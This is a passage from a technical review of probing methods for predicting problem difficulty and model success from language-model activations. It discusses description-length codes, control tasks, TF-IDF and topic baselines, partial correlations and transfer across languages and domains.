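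Bob doesn't have a trained probe to begin with, so the total has to include the cost of obtaining one. In the online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, and retrain after each block. With K classes and S blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented case with 800 questions that a model either solved or failed.

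| Questions | Training labels so far | Probability of each true label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.70 | 51.5 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.80 | 64.4 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.85 | 93.8 |

The total is about 310 bits, compared with 800 without a probe. A probe that reached the same final accuracy only after 400 examples would need many more bits, because each label in the earlier blocks would take nearly a bit to encode.

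Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which includes the probe's weights in the message:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a distribution over the weights, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how much training shifted and narrowed the distribution. The second is the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

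They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's input embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, it needed 96 and 515, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. The variational code gave the same ordering. It also pruned unneeded units from the probe, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

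Description length would suit difficulty probes well because it needs no random labels. For numerical scores with roughly normal errors, a probe with correlation r saves about −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits per label, which is 0.5 bits at r = 0.72 and 1.1 bits at r = 0.88. Lugoloobi and Russell's AMC probes reached 0.88 after only 400 questions, so their code for the AMC labels would probably be short. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust direction, which also suggests a short code.

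### The same information as the text

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection to probing. They measure what a representation contains by its mutual information with the label, which is the number of bits that knowing the representation saves in describing the label. A model computes its activations from the text alone, so they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks:

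I(label; activations) ≤ I(label; text).

If no two texts produce identical activations, one could in principle recover the text from its activations, so the activations carry as much information about the probed property as the text does. A perfect probe would then do equally well on either, and we could learn something about language from its score but nothing about the model.

The argument also applies to difficulty, including model difficulty. A fixed model with a fixed way of generating answers has a definite success rate on each question, so the text of the question determines that rate. In this sense, the activations contain no more information about the model's success than the question does, although a probe may be able to extract that information more easily from one than from the other.

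Pimentel and colleagues accept that networks may make information easier to extract, but note that ease of extraction is hard to define. They advise using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because any weaker probe underestimates the information. Their own estimates show that this is difficult in practice. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, which an embedding of the word alone reduces to 0.39 and BERT, an early transformer that also sees the context, reduces to 0.23. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no better than the one for the word alone. Context can't remove information, so the probes must have missed some of it with the limited training data they had.

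For a difficulty probe, the useful claim is that the model makes difficulty predictable from a weighted sum of its activations, fitted to a few hundred examples. Testing this claim requires a baseline to compare the activations with, such as a classifier given only the text or an untrained model.

Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on its output predicted 96.3% of the real part-of-speech tags correctly, within one percentage point of the accuracy on either trained layer. Voita and Titov found larger differences between trained and random networks on other tasks. When the task was to classify the semantic relation between two words, the probe's accuracy was 75.2% on the trained network's first layer and 69.1% on the random one's. For parts of speech, accuracy differed by about two points (97.8% and 95.7%),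 but the online code for the tags took 192 kilobits with the trained network and 294 with the random one.

An untrained transformer would also mix the words of a prompt into its last token, so a probe on that model could still learn something about difficulty from the vocabulary. If that probe reached a Spearman correlation of 0.7 on AMC, for example, training could account only for the rise from 0.7 to 0.88. The probe evaluations by Yao and colleagues, Lugoloobi and Russell, and Lugoloobi and colleagues include no untrained model.

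### From words to whole prompts

Words recur in a dataset, but a mathematics problem usually appears only once. If every problem gets its own random difficulty, a probe can't learn anything from the training problems that helps it predict the difficulty of the test problems, so no probe can beat chance. This follows from Hewitt and Liang's formula for the highest possible accuracy when none of the test items occur in training, although they don't discuss whole prompts. They also distinguish their tasks, which draw one label per word type, from tasks that draw one per example.

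Experiments with random labels lead to the same conclusion. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a probe fitted to random labels for 1,000 inputs did not exceed 53% accuracy at any layer of three models, while probes for the real distinction peaked at 99% or more. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 33.2% across 13 models on a three-way task with shuffled labels, compared with 69% to 91% for the real labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, and the control probes again stayed at the baseline.

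With unique prompts, selectivity is therefore just the score minus chance, so a probe that adds up word weights would achieve high selectivity just as easily as one that reads an estimate of difficulty. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as random labels for inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too generous for unique prompts. Shuffled labels can still catch mistakes such as testing on the training questions.

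A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the contest a problem comes from. Every problem from one year's AMC 8 might get a difficulty of 0.7, and every problem from one year's HMMT 0.2. A probe could predict these labels for new problems only by recognising the contest. It would also be useful to shuffle the real scores within each contest. This keeps each contest's average but removes any connection between a particular problem and its score, so the control probe's result would show how well a probe can predict scores just by recognising the contest.

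In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran both kinds of control on a related problem. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled an activation as recovering if the direct answer was then correct. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe might just be estimating an activation's position in the reasoning. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

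| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position can be decoded by the probes to some extent, but predicting success from each position's success rate does only slightly better than chance, so position explains little of the real score. One of the 50 probes failed a control. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below the control with random labels for positions.

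Random labels for groups work poorly when there are few groups. With two sources and pass-or-fail labels, both sources get the same label half the time, which leaves the probe nothing to learn. Shuffling within groups avoids this problem, so it would suit the Bloom's taxonomy questions, which come from two datasets. Neither control covers surface differences that nobody has thought to group by. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, therefore requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets.

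Neither Yao and colleagues nor the two Lugoloobi studies report a control task. The lack of a shuffled-label control matters little, because they test on unseen inputs. Shuffling labels within each contest would be more useful, since it would show how much of the AMC score comes from recognising the contest.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Yao and colleagues argue that complexity is linearly encoded because more flexible probes hardly do better than linear ones. They compared three probes on Pythia-70M, namely a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

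| Type of probe | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| MLP | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| XGBoost | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.42 |

The MLP has about 131,600 parameters and the linear probe has 513, yet the MLP gains only 0.02 over the linear probe. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the small gain, since there were 250,000 training passages. This is decent evidence that a linear probe can extract most of what such an MLP can from this model.

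The similar performance of the three probes is much weaker evidence that the model represents complexity. If the scores depend mainly on vocabulary, and a weighted sum captures most of that dependence, all three probes will do about equally well. Hewitt and Liang's probes also had nearly identical accuracy on the real tags, even though they differed greatly in their ability to memorise. The comparison covers only the smallest of the eight models.

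In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicts majority-vote success with an average AUROC of 0.64, and an MLP reaches 0.76. They suggest from this gap that the information becomes less linear with longer reasoning, but the results for the separate test sets don't support this.

| Test set, high effort | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.855 | 0.823 |
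| GSM8K | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The MLP is worse on both large sets. Its whole advantage comes from AIME, where the model's two failures are far too few to compare the probes. For AMC, the paper lists identical AUROCs for the two probes at all three effort levels, so one row may be a copy of the other.

On the AMC success rate, the MLP does far worse than the linear probe at high effort, with a Spearman correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40. The MLP may have overfitted, since it had hundreds of thousands of weights and only 640 training questions, so this gap doesn't show that the information is linear. Even on human difficulty, where the signal is strong, the MLP scored 0.77 to 0.80 on GPT-OSS, below the linear probe's 0.83 to 0.84. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the most powerful probe depends on having enough data to train it.

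### Compressing the activations

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the probe on Gemma-2-2B might be memorising. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the complexity scores. They then trained new probes on only the top components. The Pearson correlation was 0.72 with 200 components, about a tenth of the total, and 0.79 with all of them. They argue that memorisation would have needed many more components.

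Memorisation could not plausibly explain this probe's score, because the probe was tested on 10,000 passages that were not in its training data. Even on the training data, a probe with about 2,000 weights fitted to 250,000 passages with random labels would explain less than 1% of the variance in those labels, and it would explain none on new passages.

The PCA result is also weak evidence of how complexity is encoded. The top 200 components contain 75.6% of the variance of the activations. If the probe's direction had no special relation to the components, these 200 would on average keep 75.6% of the variance of the probe's predictions. The correlation would then fall from 0.79 to 0.79 × √0.756, or about 0.69.

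| Components | Share of activation variance | Correlation reported | Expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75.6% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 88.4% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| All | 100% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The reported correlations are only slightly higher than those expected for a random direction. Complexity may be a little more concentrated in the main directions of variation than expected by chance. Those directions probably also separate code from novels and research papers, since the passages come from varied sources.

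*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reduces activations to 64 random combinations of their dimensions. Because the reduced activations keep part of the original information, the paper treats the result as a measure of compression, not as a chance baseline. An exploratory analysis in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found difficulty spread over many directions, which counts against assuming that a few components hold it.

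Yao and colleagues also varied the ridge penalty λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and the error barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the RMSE stayed between 1.2605 and 1.2612. The penalty had little effect because there was so much data. In their solution for the weights, λ is added to a sum over all passages, not an average, so with 200,000 passages in a cross-validation fold, a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as adding 0.005 to the variance of each activation dimension. The stable error confirms that this probe isn't overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the probe learned the rule by itself.

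### Choosing the best layer and token

Searching over layers and tokens for the best probe can inflate the reported score, because some probes score higher by chance. Each score that Lugoloobi and Russell report is the best of up to 400. A correlation of 0.85 measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.012. If all 400 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be roughly three standard errors too high, or nearly 0.04.

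The errors are far from independent, because every probe is tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers contain similar activations. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be only about 0.01. It would be larger for GSM8K, at about 0.03, because weaker correlations have larger standard errors. Selection therefore probably makes the gap between AMC and GSM8K look slightly smaller than it is.

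Lugoloobi and colleagues' later study reports both validation and test scores for the chosen layer and token, which allows a direct check. The table gives the AUROC for predicting majority-vote success.

| Model | AMC, validation | AMC, test | MATH, validation | MATH, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.881 | 0.848 | 0.891 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
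| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.784 | 0.735 | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.757 | 0.691 | 0.850 | 0.860 |

The average drop is 0.04 on AMC, which has 160 validation questions, and less than 0.01 on MATH, which has 1,500. Selection would be expected to produce this pattern, because chance affects scores more on small validation sets. Qwen's drop on MATH is too large to explain this way and may reflect a difference between the training and test problems. Mehrafarin and Konstas took a similar precaution by choosing the ridge penalty through separate cross-validation within the training folds, so the questions used for scoring did not influence it.

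For human difficulty, scores were higher in the later test on 2,975 AMC questions than in the earlier cross-validation. This was true for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and also for the instruction-tuned 7B version, whose score rose from 0.842 to 0.87. The gain from extra training questions evidently exceeded any loss from removing the luck of selection, so the high AMC scores are not a product of searching over layers and tokens.

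## Controls for topic, wording and length, and tests on new data

A probe can pass every control for capacity and still detect the wrong property. Suppose a dataset contains 50 arithmetic problems, 10 of them hard, and 50 number theory problems, 40 of them hard. A probe that detects only the topic can classify 80% of the problems correctly by labeling all the number theory problems hard and all the arithmetic problems easy. But it can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones within either topic.

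Researchers can estimate how much of a probe's score could come from topic, wording and length. They can also test the probe on data where those properties are no longer correlated with difficulty.

### Partial correlations

A partial correlation estimates how closely a probe's predictions p follow difficulty d after one subtracts whatever a control variable t predicts about each of them:

r(p,d | t) = [r(p,d) − r(p,t) · r(d,t)] / √[(1 − r(p,t)²)(1 − r(d,t)²)]

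Let t be the average difficulty of a problem's topic, and suppose the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty. If the probe mostly detects topic, its predictions might have a correlation of 0.95 with t. If t also has a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty, the partial correlation between predictions and difficulty, controlling for t, is (0.80 − 0.76)/√(0.0975 × 0.36), or 0.21. If predictions and difficulty each have a correlation of only 0.60 with t, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.69, although the ordinary correlation is still 0.80.

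The same formula applied to ranks gives a partial Spearman correlation. With several controls, researchers regress p and d separately on all of them and correlate the residuals.

The formula also implies a floor. If the probe has a correlation of r with difficulty and the controls together have a lower correlation of R, the partial correlation can't fall below

√[(r² − R²) / (1 − R²)].

A control that predicts difficulty much worse than the probe therefore can't explain away the probe's score, however much the two overlap.

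### What the words alone predict

The usual text-only baseline is a linear model on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF counts each word in a text and multiplies the count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts. In the basic version, the factor for a word found in n of N texts is log(N/n). In a set of 640 problems, the factor is 0 for a word found in all of them and about 4.9 for a word found in five.

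Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted this baseline to both kinds of AMC label, and also tried question length alone. The table gives Spearman correlations. The last column applies the floor to the paper's figures, with the TF-IDF prediction as the control.

| Label and model | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length | Probe after removing TF-IDF, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human difficulty** | | | | |
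| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| **Success rate** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
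| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Length barely predicts human difficulty and predicts the model's success only slightly better. Word counts are much better predictors, but they leave much of the probe's score unexplained. Even in the worst case, the probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would have a correlation of 0.65 with human difficulty after the TF-IDF prediction is removed.

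A probe could beat TF-IDF by recognising topics better, without detecting difficulty. A TF-IDF model has to learn the weight of every word separately, and 640 training problems contain most technical terms only a few times. If "circumcircle" occurs in training and "circumradius" only in the test set, the weight learned for the first word doesn't help with the second. A language model's activations will probably be similar for the two words, so a probe can apply what it learned from one to the other.

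Embeddings from a separate text model would be a fairer baseline because they also place related words close together. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report this baseline for AMC, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do for trivia questions, where the embeddings usually beat the probe.

The probes' advantage over word counts is smaller for some pass-or-fail labels. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, TF-IDF reaches an AUROC of up to 0.86, and the best probe reaches 0.91. On the three mathematics sets, TF-IDF averages 0.58 to 0.72, and the probes average 0.64 to 0.85. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, question length alone averages 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The 30 AIME questions account for a third of the weight in these averages, so differences of this size mean little.

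Raimondi and Gabbrielli report that their probes assign about 90% of questions to the right level of Bloom's taxonomy, compared with 73% for TF-IDF and 62% for sentence embeddings. TF-IDF may do better than sentence embeddings because it keeps exact words such as "justify" and "design", while a sentence embedding mostly summarises what a question is about. A keyword search produced all the labels at the top two levels, so exact words would help predict them.

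The most informative baseline would be a classifier that uses that list of keywords. TF-IDF isn't given the list, so it has to learn the keywords from 940 training questions. A probe has an advantage because the language model has already learned from other text that "appraise" is close to "evaluate". The 17-point gap could therefore come from recognising more of the keywords rather than from representing cognitive demand. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also point out that the text classifiers' mistakes are more scattered across levels than the probes'. Missing keywords would also scatter mistakes, because a classifier has little basis for predicting the level of a question when the decisive word wasn't in its training data.

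Length is a smaller concern. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found no significant difference in question length between levels, although the p-value of 0.053 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If they used an ordinary analysis of variance, the levels account for about 1% of the variation in length, far too little to explain 90% accuracy.

For rated complexity, there is no comparison with a model that uses counts of each word. Yao and colleagues compare their linear probe with an MLP and XGBoost, but all three use activations. A word-count model would probably do well, because vocabulary and specialised subject matter make up 35% of the rubric, and 250,000 training passages are enough to learn weights for most words.

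*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* offers a better check on wording. Its probes predict how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B will write when it reasons about an olympiad problem, with Spearman correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 on held-out problems. Surface features explain about half of the variance in the probes' predictions. TF-IDF did almost as well as the probes on the paper's main test, which has only 34 labelled cases, but it was much worse than the probes at predicting reasoning length for the 497 problems used to develop them. With only the small test set, the activations would have seemed to add almost nothing.

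The probes in that study use four different models, and their predictions correlate with one another at 0.926 or higher. If all these figures apply to the same problems, any two models' predictions still have a partial correlation of about 0.8 after controlling for the true reasoning length, so the probes largely make the same mistakes. This would be expected if they all detect the same properties of the text, but they also share the same training labels, including any noise in them.

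### Removing topic from the DeepMath scores

The partial correlations from Lee and colleagues are the most direct test of topic so far, and they count against the simple reading of the DeepMath results. The second column shows the probes' ordinary Spearman correlations with the difficulty levels, and the fourth shows the partial correlations after controlling for next-token entropy, prompt length and topic. The other two columns are calculated from the published figures.

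| Model | Probe | After entropy only (calculated) | After entropy, length and topic | Controls' own correlation with difficulty, at least (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.79 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.84 | 0.427 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.82 | 0.291 | 0.80 |

Lee and colleagues stress that the probe keeps a positive correlation in every model. That is true, but in Qwen almost nothing is left.

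Topic must be responsible for most of the drop. Controlling for entropy alone would lower Qwen's score only to 0.79, a figure one can work out from the paper's correlation between entropy and difficulty after controlling for the probe. Token counts correlate with difficulty by at most 0.246 in any of the models, although the paper doesn't make clear whether it counts the tokens of the prompt.

The scores could fall this far only if the controls predict difficulty nearly as well as the probes do. A list of topics and a little extra information would therefore be enough to rank the DeepMath problems about as accurately as a probe that uses thousands of activation values.

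Whether that is plausible depends on how narrow the topics are. In He and colleagues' dataset, each topic is a path through a hierarchy. For instance, a line integral around an ellipse is filed under calculus, integral calculus, techniques of integration and multi-variable, in that order, and has a difficulty of 8. A narrow topic like "multi-variable techniques of integration" is a much better guide to a problem's difficulty than a broad one like "calculus". Lee and colleagues don't report which level of the hierarchy they used, how they turned topics into numbers, or how many problems the correlations cover. If the topics were narrow and each had few problems, the remaining correlations would also be noisy.

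Topic may be a confound here, or it may be part of what makes a problem hard. Research-level set theory is hard partly because it requires concepts that take years to learn, and controlling for topic removes that real difference along with any spurious one. Topic is good evidence for sorting a mixed set of problems by difficulty, so the ordinary correlation of 0.846 is the relevant figure for that use. But to support the claim that a model estimates how hard a particular problem is, the probe would have to tell an easy integral from a hard one. The partial correlation is much better evidence about that, and for Qwen it gives the claim hardly any support.

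The labels complicate both readings. If GPT-4o based its ratings largely on topic, topic would predict the levels well even if it had little to do with how often anyone solves the problems. To check this, one could test whether models fail more often on higher-level problems within a single topic.

Noise in the ratings is a less convincing explanation for the low figure. If the controls explain 71% of the variance in the levels, as they must in Qwen's case, and another 10% is noise, a probe that predicted all the rest would still have a partial correlation of about 0.8.

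### The DeepMath probes on MATH

Lee and colleagues also applied their probes, without refitting, to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in seven subjects with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. All three probes ranked the problems better than chance, but far less accurately than on DeepMath.

| Model | DeepMath | MATH500 | MATH500, average within subjects | Expected from a narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
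| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.467 | 0.492 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.246 | 0.220 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.43 |

Part of the drop is expected, because MATH has no research-level problems like those in DeepMath. The last column shows the results expected if difficulty in MATH had a third of the spread it has in DeepMath and the probes' errors stayed the same size. A third is a reasonable guess for Qwen, whose average prediction rises by 2.2 points from the easiest MATH level to the hardest, compared with 6.9 points across DeepMath. Under this assumption, the narrower range alone could explain the results in Qwen and Llama, but not in the DeepSeek model.

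Lee and colleagues suggest that training the DeepSeek model on another model's reasoning compressed the differences related to difficulty. This fits the DeepSeek model's predictions on MATH, which rise only from 3.3 to 3.9. It fits less well with the results on DeepMath, where the model has the highest score of the three and keeps the most after the controls for topic.

The correlations within subjects are about the same as the overall ones, so the probes aren't ranking MATH problems by recognising algebra or geometry. This is the best evidence that the Qwen probe detects more than broad subject, but it seems to conflict with the partial correlation of 0.100. The two results may both hold if the controls on DeepMath used narrow topics, because a probe could still rank algebra problems by whether they concern linear equations or complex roots. Neither study shows that the probes detect more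 than these narrow topics.

Lee and colleagues also report that their probes predict low difficulty for the grade-school problems in GSM8K. This is a much easier test, because a probe can pass it by detecting only the topic, such as whether a problem is about selling clips to friends or about projective planes.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a direction that predicts success on TriviaQA, then tested it unchanged on five other sets of questions. They did the same with a classifier trained on embeddings of the trivia questions. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

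| Test set | Example | Direction | Embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | general knowledge | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Cities | the country a given city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Notable people | a politician's year of birth | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | the winner of an event in 1948 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 |

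The embedding classifier is slightly better on trivia, but the direction transfers much better to questions about cities, people and arithmetic. The classifier presumably learned which trivia subjects the model was bad at, and that doesn't help predict which birth years the model knows. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal about the model's competence.

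The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier's weights were tuned to the trivia questions, while the direction is a simple difference between two averages and adapts less to the peculiarities of those questions. Computing the same difference from the embeddings would show how much of the advantage comes from the activations and how much from the simpler method. The direction may also track how well known something is, a signal that would transfer between all the factual sets.

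The direction works well on plain arithmetic but fails on GSM8K, so the split is between short questions and word problems with several steps. The paper instead describes it as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness. The models had to answer GSM8K without writing out their working, so it remains open whether the direction would predict success in ordinary use.

Directions learned from the smaller datasets transfer less reliably, and most are nearly perpendicular to one another, with the cities and people directions the main exception. The researchers infer that some of these directions capture cues specific to their dataset. TriviaQA covers so many subjects that no single cue works for all of them, which is probably why its direction transfers best. The same reasoning would favour training a difficulty probe on several datasets at once.

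Even a successful probe can mislead on new data if its prediction is used as a proxy for something else. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* uses predicted difficulty to guess whether a correct answer will survive a rewording of the problem or a contradictory premise. On olympiad problems, answers to easier problems survive more often, and the probe predicts survival with an AUROC of 0.88. On MATH problems, the relation reverses and the AUROC is 0.35, which is below chance.

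The reversal on MATH probably comes from how the test set was built. One damaging kind of rewriting moves a problem to a different setting, and the test's makers applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. Among the 39 MATH problems not rewritten this way, easier problems again had more robust answers. The researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal, so they consider this explanation plausible but unconfirmed.

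### The same problems in 21 languages

Translating a problem changes almost every word but not its difficulty. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems into 20 languages, including Italian, German and Swahili. They trained each probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on 1,000 other problems, both in that language and in each of the others. No test problem appeared in the training set in any language. The table gives average Spearman correlations at the best layer for each pair of languages.

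| Model | Layers | Same language | Average best layer | Different language | Average best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 12 | 0.761 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 23 | 0.771 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 30 | 0.783 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 14 | 0.783 | 9 |

A probe's score drops by only 0.03 to 0.07 when the language changes, so it does not depend on particular English words. This is stronger evidence than beating TF-IDF, because a word-count model trained on Italian would barely work on Swahili.

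Civelli and colleagues argue that the results of testing probes across languages support difficulty as a high-level signal rather than a by-product of surface features of language. The results are evidence against the probe relying on wording, but a probe that detected only topic would transfer just as well, since a number theory problem is still about number theory when translated into Swahili. Numbers, equations and variable names also stay mostly the same in translation, and they reveal a lot about a problem. It would help to compare the probe with two simple baselines, one given only the symbols and numbers and the other given only the topic.

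Civelli and colleagues also conclude that difficulty takes two forms, one shared across languages in early layers and one specific to each language in late layers. Early layers do transfer better across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the layer that is best for same-language probing lowers the cross-language score by 0.177, to about 0.61. They first described transfer from the late layers as "poor" but changed this to "weaker" in the published version, which fits the numbers better.

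The gain from late layers is tiny, however. Moving the same-language probe to the layer that transfers best lowers its score by only 0.014 in Llama-3.1-8B and by at most 0.015 in any model. Even some of this difference may be due to chance, because Civelli and colleagues chose both the layer and the ridge penalty using scores on the test problems. In Qwen3-8B, the best same-language layer is on average the 14th of 36, which is before the middle of the network. The results fit a simpler account in which difficulty is about equally readable from the middle of the network onwards, while the activations for different languages become less similar.

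### Held-out topics

Researchers can train a probe on some topics and test it on others, instead of correcting for topic afterwards. If the probe has learned to rate number theory problems as hard, that association won't help it on a test set that contains only geometry.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly, first from its activations and then from the embeddings of a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters. Their probe is a small three-layer network rather than a linear one. The table shows AUROCs for test questions from the same domains as the training questions and from different domains.

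| Dataset | Embeddings, same domains | Probe, same domains | Embeddings, different domains | Probe, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mintaka | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On ParaRel, a probe scores 0.89, but a tiny model with no access to Llama scores 0.83. Llama answers nearly all the questions correctly in some of ParaRel's domains and nearly none in others, so recognising the domain is enough to score well. Some of Llama's apparent failures are correct answers that ParaRel marks wrong. For example, the dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. On Mintaka, separating the domains lowers the probe's score by only 0.03.

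Seo and colleagues subtract the embedding score from the probe score to estimate how much the probe uses information about the model itself. For ParaRel, the difference rises from 0.06 to 0.13 when the domains differ, and they infer that the probe then uses more of this information. But these differences in AUROC aren't directly comparable, because scores closer to 1 have less room to improve. The probe removes 35% of the embeddings' ranking errors when the domains are the same and 30% when they differ, so by that measure its advantage hardly changes.

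They also tested the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, after telling it to answer in one word. When the test domains differed from the training domains, this measure did better than the probe on ParaRel (0.73 vs. 0.70) and Mintaka (0.76 vs. 0.73), but not on Explain. The confidence measure has almost nothing to fit, so it can't pick up patterns specific to one domain.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies the held-out design to IRT difficulty. It covers eight kinds of planning task, such as finding the first invalid step in a plan or naming an action that can never become possible. The researchers used language models' results to estimate two difficulty scores for each question. They trained ridge probes on seven kinds of task and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each kind had been held out once. The table gives the mean squared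 error, so lower is better.

| Input to the ridge regression | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations, after removing surface features | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Type of task only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The surface features are four properties of the planning problem, such as the number of possible actions and the length of the plan. The baseline for type of task can't work in this design, because the regression is tested on a type that was not in its training data. Its error of 4.00 is therefore roughly the error from always guessing the average.

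The activations lower that error by 18% in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one. This transfer is real but modest, and well below what the AMC scores might suggest. The researchers conclude that the signal gets stronger with model size, but after they remove the surface features, the smaller model shows the larger improvement over guessing, and the larger model's improvement shrinks to 10%. They also chose the best layer by its error on the held-out tasks, which makes both models' results look slightly better than they should.

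### Matched comparisons

A stricter design compares cases that are alike in everything except the property of interest. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) does this for probes meant to predict, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether an attempt will succeed. Across different problems, a probe on the first four tokens of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning has an AUROC of 0.849. The researchers then collected 256 attempts at each of 22 problems and found that the same probe did no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same problem.

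The probe had been detecting which problems were hard, not how the attempt was going. In a related test on DeepSeek-R1, the researchers ignored the reasoning and scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score alone reached an AUROC of 0.873. The finding is mildly encouraging for research on difficulty because it shows that such probes pick up something about the problem. It can't show whether they pick up difficulty or topic, because both are the same for every attempt at a given problem.

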